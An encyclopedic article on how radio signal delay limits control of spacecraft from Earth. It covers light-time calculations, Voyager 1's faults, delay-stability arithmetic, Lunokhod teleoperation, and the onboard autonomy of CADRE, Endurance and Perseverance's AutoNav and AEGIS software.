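# Signal delay and onboard autonomy beyond Earth orbit

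## How signal delay limits control from Earth

People on Earth control spacecraft by radio, which travels at the speed of light, about 299,800 kilometres per second. No known signal goes faster. A command takes over a second to reach the Moon, between 3 and 22 minutes to reach Mars, and hours to reach the outer planets, and the reply takes just as long to return. Some events, such as a landing on Mars or the last seconds before a probe strikes an asteroid, can end before a signal could make the round trip. Engineers therefore give spacecraft *onboard autonomy*, the ability to choose actions from their own measurements without a new command from Earth. Rovers, landers, probes and asteroid impactors have all flown with some autonomy. Weapons, mines and factories far from Earth would face the same delay, which raises the question of how much control people could keep over them.

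### Light time

*Light time* is the time a signal takes to travel one way between Earth and a spacecraft, calculated as the distance divided by the speed of light. The distance to Mars varies between 55.7 and 401 million kilometres, according to the Canadian Space Agency's *Planet Mars in numbers*, because the two planets circle the Sun at different speeds. At the nearest point, the light time is 55,700,000 km ÷ 299,792 km/s, or about 186 seconds. *Round-trip time* is twice the light time, and it is the shortest possible delay between an event at the spacecraft and the arrival of a reply from Earth.

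| Place | Distance from Earth | Light time (one way) | Round-trip time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geostationary orbit, where satellites keep pace with Earth's rotation | 35,786 km | 0.12 s | 0.24 s |
| Moon, average | 384,400 km | 1.3 s | 2.6 s |
| Mars, nearest | 55.7 million km | 3 min 6 s | 6 min 12 s |
| Mars, farthest | 401 million km | 22 min 18 s | 44 min 35 s |
| Jupiter, typical | 778 million km | 43 min | 1 h 27 min |
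| Pluto, nearest | 4.28 billion km | about 4 h | about 8 h |
| Pluto, farthest | 7.53 billion km | about 7 h | about 14 h |
| Voyager 1, 18 November 2026 | 25.9 billion km | 24 h | 48 h |

The Jupiter row gives a middle value. Light takes about 8 minutes 20 seconds to travel from the Sun to Earth, so the round trip can be up to 17 minutes longer or shorter depending on where Earth is in its orbit.

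Voyager 1, which NASA launched in 1977, is the most distant machine people have built. It passed one light-day from Earth at 10:16:07 UTC on 18 November 2026, according to EarthSky's *Voyager 1 reaches 1 light-day from Earth!* (2026). ABC News' *NASA's Voyager 1 phones home from an awe-inspiring one light-day away* (2026) describes how flight controllers had to wait until the next day for the signal that confirmed it. Suzanne Dodd, who manages the project at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL), says in JPL's *NASA's Voyager 1 Conserves Power, Resolves Brief Communications Pause* (2026) that anyone who says hello to the probe must then go home and "wait two days" for the answer.

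### Acting on an old picture

By the time an order from Earth takes effect, the information it is based on is at least one signal round trip old. Suppose a machine ten light-minutes away takes a picture at noon. The picture reaches Earth at 12:10, and even if a controller responds instantly, the order arrives at 12:20. The controller chose it without seeing anything that changed around the machine in those twenty minutes.

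The *response time from Earth* is the round-trip time plus the time people need to notice something, decide what to do, check the command and get an antenna, so it is usually much longer than the round trip alone. Soon after Voyager 2 flew past Neptune in 1989, its twin Voyager 1 began sending a radio wave with no data on it. The round trip was then 11 hours, and NASA's antennas tracked the probe for about 12 hours a day. JPL's *Interruption of Voyager 2 telemetry signal* (which concerns Voyager 1, despite its title) reports that a tracking pass early on Monday went well and that engineers found the fault when the next pass began at about 4:30 that afternoon. They worked out what was wrong and sent a reset command. The interruption lasted until midnight on Tuesday, about 31 hours after they noticed it, so signal travel accounted for only about a third of the wait.

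Signal delay can account for a far smaller share of the time needed to diagnose a fault. Voyager 1 began sending unreadable data in November 2023, but the team did not send the command that made it return a copy of the suspect computer's memory until early March. That copy led them to a small section of corrupted memory, according to NASA's *Engineers Pinpoint Cause of Voyager 1 Issue, Are Working on Solution*. One exchange of signals took just under two days at the time. The team spent the rest of those months on failed attempts and on thinking about a computer built in the 1970s.

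A fault of the same kind was under way when the probe passed one light-day. The team learned on 14 November 2026 that the data had stopped, according to NASA's *Voyager 1 Engineers Analyze Data Issue, Ready to Confirm Light-day* (2026), and five days later engineers still did not know why. Each check they run takes at least two days to return a result, according to Jspace News' *Voyager 1 passed one light-day amid a data outage* (2026). A diagnosis that needs ten checks, each depending on the one before, would take nearly three weeks in signal travel time alone.

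### The test, and a rover near a ledge

Signal delay does not matter if the machine can wait, but Earth can decide an outcome only if the response time from Earth is shorter than the time left before the outcome becomes fixed. Amini, Azari and colleagues (2020) make the same comparison in *Advancing the Scientific Frontier with Increasingly Autonomous Systems*. When the characteristic timescale of a command loop through the ground exceeds that of events around the spacecraft, they write, plans made in advance can no longer assure safe control. Most of this group work at NASA and want the agency to invest more in autonomy, but the comparison does not depend on that.

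Suppose a rover is rolling towards a ledge at 10 centimetres per second. Its camera takes a picture one metre from the edge, ten seconds before the rover would reach it.

Suppose a rover on the Moon is moving at 10 centimetres per second when its camera shows a hazard 1 metre ahead. The picture takes 1.3 seconds to reach Earth, the controller takes 2 seconds to see the hazard and press stop, and the command takes another 1.3 seconds to reach the rover. The rover travels 46 centimetres in those 4.6 seconds, which leaves 54 centimetres for braking.

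Suppose a rover on Mars is moving at about 10 centimetres per second and photographs a ledge one metre ahead. When Mars is nearest Earth, the picture takes 3 minutes and 6 seconds to arrive, and the rover would have gone over the ledge nearly three minutes earlier. A stop command sent immediately would reach the rover 6 minutes and 12 seconds after it took the picture, by which time it could have travelled 37 metres on open ground. For the command to arrive before the rover reached the ledge, the rover would have to move at less than 2.7 millimetres per second, or about 9.7 metres per hour, even if operators responded instantly. When Mars is farthest away, the limit falls to about 1.3 metres per hour.

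The same numbers determine the *last human decision*, the latest moment at which an order sent from Earth can still change what the machine does. For the lunar rover, this moment comes 1.3 seconds before it reaches the edge, when the newest picture on the controller's screen shows the rover 26 centimetres away. For the Martian rover, it comes more than three minutes before the edge, and the controller would have to recognise the ledge in a picture taken from 37 metres away. When Mars is farthest from Earth, that distance is over 260 metres. If the ledge can't be seen in a picture taken from that far away, a controller on Earth can't stop the rover in time by watching it, however alert they are.

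Operators work around the delay by moving the rover in short steps. They order a drive of perhaps 50 centimetres, let the rover stop, and look at the new pictures before ordering the next. A parked rover on firm ground can wait for hours, so the response time from Earth no longer matters. Driving this way is slow, which is one reason newer Mars rovers plan much of their own driving. The method also assumes that stopping is safe. *Autonomy for Space Robots* (Nesnas, Fesq and Volpe, 2021) gives the example of a rover slipping on a steep slope, which keeps moving whatever its last order was and has to react before anyone on Earth knows.

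The effect of a signal delay depends on how it compares with the timescale of the event being controlled. *A Computational Framework for Cross-Domain Mission Design and Onboard Cognitive Decision Support* (de Curtò, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) describes its "Autonomy Necessity Score" as derived from the ratio of the two, but its formula contains only the delay. The score is log₁₀(τ + 1) ÷ 5, capped at 1, where τ is the round-trip time in seconds. A landing on Mars, which lasts seven minutes, therefore gets the same score of 0.585 as a group of navigation satellites circling Mars on predictable orbits. Voyager 1 would get the maximum score, but people on Earth still make most of the decisions about it because very little happens in interstellar space during a signal's two-day round trip.

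### Why steering through a delay must be slow

The rover at the ledge needed only one order. Continuous steering adds a problem because the controller sends each correction before seeing the effects of the earlier ones.

The simplest model has one quantity, x, the rover's distance to the right of the line it should follow. The controller steers it back at a speed proportional to the offset in view. That speed is k times the offset, where k is the correction rate. With no delay, the offset shrinks smoothly however large k is. Now let T be the delay between a state of the rover and the arrival of the order that responds to it. The rate of change of x at time t then depends on where the rover was at time t − T:

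x′(t) = −k · x(t − T)

Suppose a rover has been sitting one metre to the right of the line, and k times T equals 1. Every order that arrives during the first delay is based on an offset of one metre, so the rover moves left at a steady speed and reaches the line at time T. It then keeps moving left, because the orders still arriving are based on pictures taken when it was to the right of the line. The first order based on a picture of the rover on the line arrives at time 2T, when the rover is already half a metre to the left. The swings get smaller and eventually die out. If k times T equals 2 instead, the first swing carries the rover 1.5 metres past the line, further than its original offset, and each later swing is larger.

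The boundary between the two cases is a swing that neither grows nor shrinks. To find it, one tries x = e^(iωt), an oscillation of constant size with frequency ω, which turns the equation into iω = −k·e^(−iωT). The real part requires cos(ωT) = 0, and the smallest solution is ωT = π/2, meaning that the corrections arrive a quarter of a swing late. The imaginary part then gives ω = k. Therefore the loop is stable only if

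k · T < π/2 ≈ 1.57

To avoid overshooting altogether, the controller must be more cautious still and keep k times T at or below 1/e, about 0.37.

For the Moon, where T is at least 2.6 seconds, that means correcting at most 14 per cent of the visible offset per second, which is slow but usable. For Mars at its nearest the figure is about 6 per cent per minute, and at its farthest less than 1 per cent per minute. A person's reaction time lengthens T and lowers all these rates. ASU News' *Autonomous spacecraft?*, a write-up of a talk by the NASA computer scientist Jeremy Frank, calls continuous control from Earth "difficult to impossible" even at the Moon's distance. "Difficult" seems more accurate than "impossible", because the arithmetic does not rule out steering a lunar rover if it drives slowly and nothing on the ground requires a quick reaction.

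The model assumes a controller who responds only to what the picture shows. A controller who also tracks the orders already under way and calculates the rover's current position can correct faster without overshooting. How much faster depends on how accurate the calculation is.

### When prediction can stand in for a reply

Engineers can accurately calculate the position of a probe coasting through open space weeks or years ahead, because it follows the laws of gravity. They knew when Voyager 1 would be one light-day from Earth, and they could confirm the crossing from its carrier wave and computed path while the probe was sending no data. Nesnas and colleagues report that Galileo at Jupiter and Cassini at Saturn ran on stored instructions for up to 14 days at a time between antenna sessions.

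Nesnas and colleagues at JPL argue that a mission requires autonomy only when three conditions are met together: the surroundings or the spacecraft change, people could not have predicted the change, and the spacecraft must respond before its next contact with Earth. A long delay alone therefore does not call for autonomy. A probe closing in on an asteroid over several weeks may not meet the second condition, because the ground team keeps refining its estimate of the asteroid's shape and motion and has time to send new instructions. All three conditions hold in the last stage of touching the surface to take a sample, as NASA's OSIRIS-REx did in 2020.

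Some engineers favor keeping decisions on Earth. They argue that deep-space missions are rare and expensive, and that the situations that might arise are too many and too strange for a machine to reason about. Earth has experts and large computers, which they consider worth a delay of a few hours. Cassini succeeded with this approach. Nesnas and colleagues call the argument reasonable, but reply that it assumes people can predict fairly well what the machine's actions will lead to, and that the mission has the time, power and radio contact to involve them.

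Both assumptions weaken once a machine lands. Wheels can sink and drills can jam in untested soil. The best pictures of Europa, a moon of Jupiter, show nothing smaller than about six metres, so a landing team could not know beforehand what its sampling arm would meet. Heat and power limits would also keep such a lander's life short. If it had 20 days and every surprise required a day of consultation, 20 surprises would take up the whole mission, even if each delay was tolerable on its own. The reply therefore seems sound for landers, though the sceptics still have the better record on orbiters and flybys.

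### Other reasons for losing contact

Light time often gets the blame for silences that have other causes. The difference matters, because people can do something about the other causes.

Antenna availability also limits control from Earth. Spacecraft at the Moon and beyond must take turns using NASA's Deep Space Network, a set of large dishes at three sites around the globe. In October 2026 the network failed to detect Voyager 1 at two scheduled sessions 24 hours apart. The signal returned a day later, before the team had sent any command. Small spacecraft are adding to the number of users, and Amini and colleagues expect that the network will have to ration sessions more carefully.

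A low data rate can add more delay than distance does. Voyager 1 sends 160 bits per second, according to NDTV's *New Year, New Milestone* (2026). At that rate, a one-megabyte file would take almost 14 hours to send, on top of the day the signal takes to reach Earth. The rate can also drop without warning. In October 2024, the probe switched from its main transmitter to a much weaker one, and NASA could not download science data until engineers reversed the change.

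Loss of line of sight also limits control from Earth. A machine on the surface of a turning planet loses contact for part of each day unless a satellite relays its signals. Mercury turns very slowly, so its nights are long, and a lander in one NASA mission study would go six weeks without contact. Signals between Mercury and Earth take only minutes, but during those six weeks controllers could not respond to the lander until the night ended.

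The Sun can also interrupt contact with Mars. About every 26 months, Mars passes behind the Sun as seen from Earth, an arrangement called *solar conjunction*, and the hot gas around the Sun corrupts radio signals. NASA stops sending commands to its Mars spacecraft for about two weeks because a garbled command might be worse than none. Outside the worst days, a signal with a lower data rate may still get through. In a calculation by de Curtò and colleagues, a link from Mars at conjunction fails at 64,000 bits per second but works with a wide margin at 4,000.

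Limited antenna time and bandwidth can restrict control from Earth more than signal delay does. Intrepid, a NASA concept for a Moon rover, would drive 1,800 kilometres in four years and place its instruments on the ground hundreds of times. The concept study found too little of both for people to drive the rover, even though the round-trip delay is only 2.6 seconds. It would have to run mostly by itself, and according to Amini and colleagues, people could step in at most once every 6 to 16 kilometres. More antennas or a relay satellite would allow more human control on the Moon. For Mars, they would remove the gaps in contact, but only moving the controllers closer would shorten the round-trip delay of 6 to 45 minutes.

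### From teleoperation to onboard autonomy

Engineers have several ways of dividing decisions between people and machine, and they shade into one another.

In *teleoperation*, a distant person steers the machine directly, watches the result and corrects it. The person makes all the judgements. Teleoperation needs a short delay and an unbroken link, and the stability limit above applies to it in full.

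A *command sequence* is a list of timed instructions that people prepare on Earth and store on the spacecraft. Mariner 6 and 7, which flew past Mars in 1969, already used them. The spacecraft carries out each instruction at its set time, such as turning or opening a shutter, without making any judgement of its own. A sequence works at any distance, but only as well as people have forecast what the spacecraft will encounter. When something unplanned happens, a simple sequence halts and the spacecraft waits for people to respond, often in a protective state called safe mode. A slightly more complex sequence includes conditions that let the spacecraft choose between branches based on its measurements, but people write those branches in advance.

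In *supervisory control*, a person sets goals or limits and the machine works out the steps. Rover teams do this when they mark safe and forbidden ground on orbital images and let the rover find its own path within the safe area.

NASA defines *onboard autonomy* as the ability to "achieve goals while operating independently of external control". The term describes what the machine can do, while supervisory control describes what the person does, so both can apply at once, as with a rover inside its marked corridor. The degree of autonomy varies widely. A spacecraft may handle one function by itself, such as keeping a steady course during a landing, or it may plan its day by taking power, heat, movement and its own faults into account together. Nesnas and colleagues describe most spacecraft as still near the bottom of this range. People on Earth do nearly all of the perceiving and deciding,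 and missions give the spacecraft more of this work only where they have no alternative.

When a machine is given more control, people still make decisions, but they make them earlier. They study the data, choose the limits, and give *prior authorisation*, which is advance approval for an action that the machine will time or trigger itself. OSIRIS-REx's controllers had already approved its sampling attempt when it descended, but they could not see the last few metres in time to call it off.

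## Driving rovers on the Moon from Earth

The Soviet Union teleoperated two eight-wheeled rovers on the Moon from a control room in Simferopol, Crimea. Lunokhod 1 landed in November 1970 and Lunokhod 2 in January 1973. Their record is the best evidence of what people can do despite the lunar signal delay, though the drivers also had to work with very poor pictures.

### The Lunokhod crews

Driving a Lunokhod took five people. Dovgan, one of 14 officers whom the programme picked in 1968 from more than 40 candidates, describes the work in *We Don’t Need Reckless On the Moon* (2019). The driver steered by a television picture. The navigator worked out the rover's position and plotted its route, while the flight engineer monitored its systems. A fourth operator kept the rover's narrow-beam antenna pointed at Earth, because a tilt or a sharp turn could break the link. The commander took reports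 from the other four, made the final decision at critical moments, and could stop the rover at any time with a button. Two crews relieved each other every two hours, according to the hobby site Spaceflight Histories. The rover's measurements came out on 32 recording racks, each with its own operator.

Dovgan estimates that the delay rose from 2.6 seconds to an average of at least four once it included the time needed to judge the situation and the time the rover took to carry out the order. A light on the driver's console confirmed each command 4.1 seconds after the driver gave it.

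The pictures were a bigger problem. The radio link could not carry ordinary television's 25 frames per second, so the designers used a system that sent one frame every 3.2, 5.76, 10.88 or 21.12 seconds. The driver saw a series of black-and-white stills that showed the ground clearly for 8 or 9 metres ahead. A transparent film over the screen showed where the wheels would pass, with marks at 2, 4, 6 and 8 metres.

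At 1 kilometre per hour, a rover covers 28 centimetres per second, or 1.1 metres during a four-second delay. Waiting for the next picture could add up to one frame interval to that delay. At the fastest frame rate, the rover could travel 2 metres before a command based on the picture took effect. At the slowest rate, it could travel 7 metres, which is nearly all the ground the driver could see clearly. The signal's round trip accounts for only 70 centimetres of those 7 metres.

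The crews practised on about a hectare of artificial moonscape, driving a full-size model of the rover on a 110-metre cable, with the signal delay added. They learned to judge the size and distance of stones from flat pictures. Sensors recorded their heart rate and blood pressure as they drove.

### The pace and loss of Lunokhod 2

Lunokhod 1 drove 10.5 kilometres in almost 11 months, according to Scientific Russia's *10 ноября 1970 года в СССР запустили научную космическую станцию «Луна-17»*. Lunokhod 2 drove about 39 kilometres in just under four months. The distance comes from *Trundling Across the Moon*, by LROC, the team that runs the camera on a NASA lunar orbiter. Lunokhod 1 averaged about 32 metres per day and Lunokhod 2 about 340, including the lunar nights, when the rovers hibernated.

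Signal delay was not what held Lunokhod 1 back, because Lunokhod 2 kept up ten times its pace with the same delay. The second crew drove faster because they expected to have less time. According to Air & Space Magazine's *The Day a Soviet Moon Rover Refused to Stop*, an account of a declassified report by the mission's communications team, engineers had found a short circuit before launch and repeated all the tests of the communications system, which used up much of its working life. Experience with the first rover probably helped too.

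Faster driving left less time to deal with faults. On 11 February 1973, the crew saw a crater ahead and sent a stop command, but the pictures showed the rover still moving. It halted only after they had sent the command three times. Engineers traced the problem to a signal scrambler in the radio system and switched to a spare. The signal delay did not cause the fault, but it meant the crew took longer to notice it. If the driver waited 4.1 seconds for confirmation after each of the first two commands, a rover moving at 1 kilometre per hour would have rolled another 2.3 metres before the third was sent.

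Contact ended permanently on 10 May 1973, after engineers found that the temperature inside the rover had reached 47 °C, switched off its systems and closed the session. Earlier accounts blamed a driving accident the day before, when the solar panel scraped a crater wall and picked up dust. The declassified report instead stresses that the transmitters were well past their guaranteed life. Both explanations could be true, since heat can damage worn electronics. Even if the accident caused the failure, the signal delay may have had little to do with it. To help drivers see better, the communications team wanted later rovers to have cameras that could turn separately from the body and stood at least six feet above the ground.

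### Moving and waiting

In the early 1960s, William Ferrell and Thomas Sheridan, engineers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, ran laboratory experiments in which people handled objects with a simple remote manipulator. The operators saw the effect of each control movement only after a delay of up to a few seconds. They settled into the same step-by-step routine that rover teams use, which became known as *move-and-wait*.

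The waits add up. If a task takes t₀ seconds without delay, and the operator divides it into n movements with a delay of d seconds and a reaction time of r seconds after each, the total is roughly

t = t₀ + n · (d + r)

With the lunar delay of 2.6 seconds, a 20-second task with eight movements and a reaction time of 0.4 seconds takes 44 seconds in total, which is tedious but workable. With Mars at its nearest, the same task takes about 50 minutes. The formula also shows that making fewer, larger movements saves time when the delay can't be shortened. Operators can do this if the machine can carry out an order such as "drive to that rock" by itself.

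Operators do not always need to stop the rover to wait out the delay at lunar distance. Litaker, Beaton and colleagues (2025), in *Lunar Terrain Vehicle (LTV) Remote Teleoperation Studies Under Four Lunar Communication Latencies*, used a simulation of driving near the Moon's south pole to test whether a remotely controlled rover could cover 6 kilometres in 24 hours. Eight operators drove with delays of 0 and 4 seconds in April 2023, and a second study that August used 6 and 8 seconds. All the operators, including those with only half an hour of practice, got through six kinds of terrain and five planned routes. With a delay, they drove more slowly, braked more and reported a much heavier mental load.

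At the longer delays, operators often set a cruise control to between 1 and 1.5 kilometres per hour and kept moving, using a circle on the navigation display to help predict where the vehicle could go. At that speed, 6 kilometres takes four to six hours, which leaves most of the day for stops. Going slower did not always make driving easier, because the vehicle handled worse below about 0.8 kilometres per hour.

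The studies don't show exactly how much each extra second of delay affects driving, because the August operators also had better controls and about three hours of training at each delay. The simulated link also never dropped, and no real rover was at risk. Even so, the results and the Lunokhod missions show that the lunar delay doesn't rule out control from Earth. Only events that are over within about three seconds, such as a wheel breaking through a crust, need an onboard response. That response can be a simple automatic stop, and people can do the rest of the driving.

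### CADRE: three rovers and one goal

NASA's CADRE mission (Cooperative Autonomous Distributed Robotic Exploration) will use three small rovers and a base station on the side of the Moon that faces Earth, but nobody on Earth will steer the rovers. According to *Exploring the Moon will require rovers that can think for themselves* (Kanjumba, 2026), they will get a single instruction to explore a patch of ground and will spend about two weeks mapping it without a human approving each turn.

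*Planning, scheduling, and execution on the Moon* (Rabideau, Dhamani and colleagues, 2025) describes how the software turns one goal into separate jobs. Every ten seconds, the machines run a procedure that picks one of them as an "appointer". The appointer then names as leader the machine with the most margin before it gets too hot or runs low on power. The leader keeps the role unless conditions change a lot, so the role doesn't pass back and forth. Another machine, the "designated survivor", holds a copy of the leader's information. If the leader fails, planning restarts on another machine within ten seconds.

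When the rovers explore an area, people on Earth send only its boundary. The leader divides the unknown ground into one part for each rover. Each rover drives towards the edge of what it has already mapped, using its cameras to sort the ground into passable areas and obstacles. The leader merges the maps and divides up what is left. A second experiment uses radar to look below the surface, which requires the rovers to drive in formation. People choose the destination, the spacing and the largest acceptable error. The leader gives each rover a corridor and a timetable, and if one rover can't keep to its corridor, the others must stop while the leader makes a new plan.

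Heat and power limit the work more than the delay does. A timer that the planning software cannot override switches everything off after 25 minutes, and the machines restart five minutes later. The plan must keep each battery above a minimum charge, for example 20 per cent, and each processor below 65 °C. Around lunar noon, a rover can drive for only a few minutes before its processor reaches that temperature. When the Sun is low, the rovers are not at risk of overheating, but their batteries charge poorly and they may have to shut down to recover.

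The leader may be working from old information about another rover, so each rover checks a task against its own measurements before starting and drops the task if it would break a limit. This protects the individual rover but not always the team, because the others may drive on out of formation for a while if an order to stop arrives late. Rabideau and colleagues suspect that no design can fully remove this problem when messages are slow. Planning on the Moon therefore leaves a smaller version of the problem that controllers have on Earth.

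The team tested the software on areas up to 22 by 13 metres, with rocks, craters and harsh night-time shadows. But the models that drove outdoors lacked the flight rovers' temperature and battery sensors, and the flight rovers stood still in a cleanroom during their nine-hour trials. The finished rovers will not have to manage rough ground and real heat together until they are on the Moon.

A signal could make the round trip more than 500 times in each 25-minute work period, so the delay does not explain why CADRE needs this software. Rabideau and colleagues write that fixed command sequences do not suit a team of rovers that heat up at different rates, lose contact with each other or drop out. The mission is also meant to prepare the method for places where people will have less choice about using it. Kanjumba argues that an operation people must constantly supervise from Earth will not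 easily grow into an industry. That seems right, but the argument is about wages and the number of machines. At Lunokhod staffing levels, three rovers would need 15 people per shift even if radio signals were instantaneous.

People still decide where the team works and which rovers take part, and they can exclude a faulty one. CADRE will travel on IM-3, Intuitive Machines' third lunar lander. Jspace News' *Intuitive Machines revenue rises to $269 million in Q3* (2026) reports that the launch has slipped from 2026 to early 2027 on NASA's schedule.

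### FLIP's onboard computer

The rover company Astrolab is preparing a test vehicle called FLIP (FLEX Lunar Innovation Platform), which may reach the Moon before CADRE. Astrolab (2026) describes it as a platform for carrying small payloads and for "autonomous mobility operations". According to Gohd's *A supercomputer is about to launch to the moon* (2026), FLIP will also carry the first supercomputer sent to the Moon. The Times of India's *The Moon is getting an AI brain this summer* identifies the machine as a Spaceborne Computer made by HPE.

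A powerful computer makes more onboard driving possible, but it could also just analyse pictures for a person who still gives every order. With that phrase, Astrolab promises some autonomous movement but does not say how far FLIP may go between human approvals. That distance would be a more useful measure of FLIP's autonomy than processor speed.

The Griffin-1 lander is due to carry FLIP to Nobile Crater, near the Moon's south pole. By mid-October, Griffin-1 had finished its environmental tests and returned to Pittsburgh for final assembly, according to Jspace News' *Griffin-1 and the Moon landers lined up to launch next* (2026). In mid-November the launch target was still late 2026, but the lander had not yet left for Florida, so that date looks tight.

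### Endurance and the far side

The case for autonomous driving is stronger for Endurance, a proposed NASA rover. It would cross about 2,000 kilometres of the Moon's far side in four years, collect up to 100 kilograms of rock and soil at 12 sites, and bring them to astronauts near the south pole. Keane, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Final Report of the Endurance Science Workshop 2023*, write that it must drive by day and night with less frequent oversight than today's Mars rovers. They conclude that neither a person with a joystick nor a computer on Earth could maintain the necessary speed of about 1 kilometre per hour.

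The stated reason is limited contact through relay satellites, which a far-side rover needs because the Moon blocks the direct path to Earth. The concept assumes three to eight hours of contact per day. More than one of the four years is spare, so the drive has to fit into about three, which allows roughly 3,300 hours of contact at three hours per day and nearly 8,800 at eight. The route takes 2,000 hours at the rover's top speed of 1 kilometre per hour, so in theory people on Earth could steer the whole way.

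The lower figure leaves very little spare contact time. Endurance would also stop every 2 kilometres, or about 1,000 times, to take panoramas and other measurements. If operators used contact time for those stops as well, they would have about 1.3 hours for each, even if they drove at top speed between stops and left no time for sampling, faults or detours. Keane and colleagues therefore seem right that the mission as planned needs onboard driving, but the reason is the relay schedule. Intrepid, the near-side concept from which Endurance developed, faced a similar shortage of antenna time.

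Driving is a separate task from deciding what is worth stopping for. Keane and colleagues treat autonomous driving as a requirement for Endurance and autonomous science as an option. They recall the orange soil that Apollo 17's astronauts found in 1972, which nobody had predicted from orbit. A self-driving rover could pass something similar and be kilometres away before a scientist saw the picture. Onboard software could flag unusual ground and stop the rover, but people would first have to decide what kinds of unusual ground justify a delay, and the basic plan sets aside no time for detours.

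Endurance was still at the earliest stage of planning in 2024, and a team had yet to define its scientific requirements. NASA has since ordered a landing for another nuclear-powered rover, PROMISE, which is due to launch in late 2028 and work near the south pole for 18 months. More relay satellites could give people on Earth enough contact time to drive a rover like Endurance. Someone would still have to be at the controls for 2,000 hours, which is 1,000 of the two-hour turns that the Lunokhod crews worked.

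## Perseverance: a Mars rover that plans its own day

NASA's Perseverance rover landed in Jezero Crater on Mars in February 2021 to look for signs of ancient life and collect rock samples. Mars is too far away for people to steer the rover as the Lunokhod crews did on the Moon, so operators on Earth send it a plan for one or more *sols* (Martian days of about 24 hours and 40 minutes). The rover's software chooses many of the details, including its path, some of the rocks it measures and when each job starts. On 11 October 2026, Perseverance broke the record for distance driven on another world, with over 45 kilometres, according to JPL's *NASA’s Perseverance Sets Off-World Record for Total Distance Driven* (2026).

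### One sol, from downlink to uplink

Planning starts with the *downlink*, the data that the rover sends to Earth through an orbiter towards the end of its working day. Engineers check the rover's health and find out where it stopped. Scientists study the new pictures and choose what to measure. Rover planners draw the next route and work out the arm's movements. The team then combines everything into one file, tests it in a simulation and sends it to Mars, a step called the *uplink*, before the rover's next working day begins.

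The planning shift takes 6.5 hours on average, according to *Mars 2020 Simple Planner Operations Rollout* (Waldram, 2025), a JPL engineer's talk on the rover's scheduling software. Even when Mars is farthest from Earth, signal travel adds only 45 minutes, about a tenth of the total. Waiting for the next contact usually adds more time than signal travel does.

| | People decide before the sol | Perseverance decides during the sol |
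|---|---|---|
| Driving | Route, forbidden areas, limits on tilt and slip | Path around obstacles, when to stop |
| Laser measurements | What kind of rock to prefer | Which rock to measure |
| Timetable | Activities, priorities, permitted times, lowest battery charge | Start times, naps, heating, whether there is room for extras |
| Arm and drill | Target, position, force limits | Whether to stop because a force is too high |
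| Failures | Cause and remedy | Which of the remaining activities can still go ahead |

Humans therefore make their last decision about most of a sol's work when they uplink the plan, and many plans cover more than one sol. In July 2024, the rover drilled a core from Cheyava Falls, a rock with features that ancient microbes might have left. The drilling took place on the second sol of a three-sol plan, according to *Trusted AI on Mars* (Chien, 2025), a talk by a co-head of JPL's artificial intelligence group. People had chosen the rock and approved the drilling in advance.

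Perseverance needs instructions for a sol or more at a time because opportunities for contact are limited, according to Gaines, Chien and colleagues (2022) in *Onboard Planning for the Mars 2020 Perseverance Rover*. Signal delay alone would not force operators to plan so far ahead. The rover averages about 93 metres per hour when it steers itself, so its longest drive in one sol, 411.7 metres, would take nearly four and a half hours at that speed. A signal could make the round trip at least five times during such a drive. With a constant link, operators could watch and order a halt, although the rover might cover another 69 metres before the order arrived.

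### AutoNav: from pictures to a path

AutoNav, the rover's self-driving software, repeats a short cycle as the rover moves. Two cameras side by side photograph the ground ahead. Each stone appears in a slightly different place in the two pictures, and the software uses the difference to calculate how far away the stone is. It adds the results to a height map of the surroundings. It then plots many possible paths towards the next *waypoint*, a fixed point on the route sent from Earth, and estimates how long and how difficult each would be to drive.

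The rover then runs a slower check on these paths one at a time, starting with the highest-ranked. It calculates the range of heights at which each wheel could end up, then uses the worst case to work out how far the rover could tilt and how close its underside could come to a rock. The rover drives a short way along the first path that passes and repeats the cycle. If no path passes, it stops and waits for people to intervene.

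The rover also treats forbidden areas marked by planners as obstacles. This lets planners keep it away from hazards that the height map doesn't show, such as soft sand, which can look as flat as firm ground.

The rover uses *visual odometry* to check whether its wheels are gripping, which the height map does not show either. It tracks features from one picture to the next to measure how far it has moved. If the wheels turn far enough to cover 1 metre but the rover advances only 40 centimetres, the slip is 60 per cent. The rover stops if slip exceeds a limit the team has set.

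Earlier rovers had simpler versions of this software and had to stop to plan their routes. Sojourner, in 1997, stopped every 13 centimetres, and Spirit and Opportunity went at most half a metre between stops. Perseverance has faster cameras and a second computer just for images, so it can plan while it drives, according to *Autonomous systems help NASA's Perseverance do more science on Mars* (2023). In the summer of 2023 it crossed a dense boulder field called Snowdrift Peak. The straight route was 520 metres long, but the rover drove 759 metres, largely because it had to avoid rocks that weren't visible in the orbital images. The crossing took six sols of driving, and one of the rover planners estimated that Curiosity, NASA's previous rover, would have needed 12 more sols.

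By December 2025, AutoNav had steered around obstacles by itself for 31.9 of the 42.3 kilometres driven, or about 75 per cent, according to *Roving on the Edge* (Maimone, Verma and colleagues, 2026). For another 23 per cent, the rover followed a path sent from Earth. The paper also gives the autonomous share as over 90 per cent, which must rest on a looser definition or a different period. AutoNav was slightly faster than directed driving, at 93 metres per hour against 82, but people may take over on harder ground, so the difference doesn't show that AutoNav drives better.

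For two months in the spring of 2024, AutoNav could not drive at all because the ground was too steep or too rocky. The team had forbidden it to climb slopes steeper than 16 degrees, a limit based on how badly a test rover performed in pure sand. The rover could not change this limit itself. Engineers ran simulations with many random variations to see whether steeper slopes would be safe, then raised the limit and changed the software. When they installed a larger update in August 2025, they had to leave some of the new functions switched off. They had not been able to finish testing those functions because several wheel motors had been taken from the rover's twin on Earth for endurance tests.

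### Choosing what to measure

AEGIS (Autonomous Exploration for Gathering Increased Science) lets Perseverance start measuring rocks with a laser on its mast as soon as it finishes a drive, before anyone on Earth has seen them. If the rover waited for instructions, it would lose the rest of the sol. The laser turns a tiny spot of rock into glowing vapour, and the colours of the light show which elements the rock contains.

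AEGIS searches a picture from the navigation camera for edges that form a closed outline, which probably belongs to a rock or a patch of bedrock. It measures the size, shape, brightness and position of each candidate. It discards those that the laser can't reach and ranks the rest by how well they match a description from the scientists, who might want large, pale pieces of bedrock. Then it points the laser at the best match and fires. The scientists receive the laser measurement together with their first pictures of the place.

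*Adaptive Sampling with PIXL on the Mars Perseverance Rover* (Lawson, Kizovski and colleagues, 2024) traces the method to software on Opportunity that picked rocks for closer photographs during long drives. Curiosity began to use AEGIS routinely in 2016. Over 2.5 kilometres of new ground, AEGIS picked the scientists' first-choice type of rock more than 93 per cent of the time, while pointing the laser without looking would have succeeded about 24 per cent of the time. A bad choice does little harm, since the scientists can order another measurement if the rover is still there.

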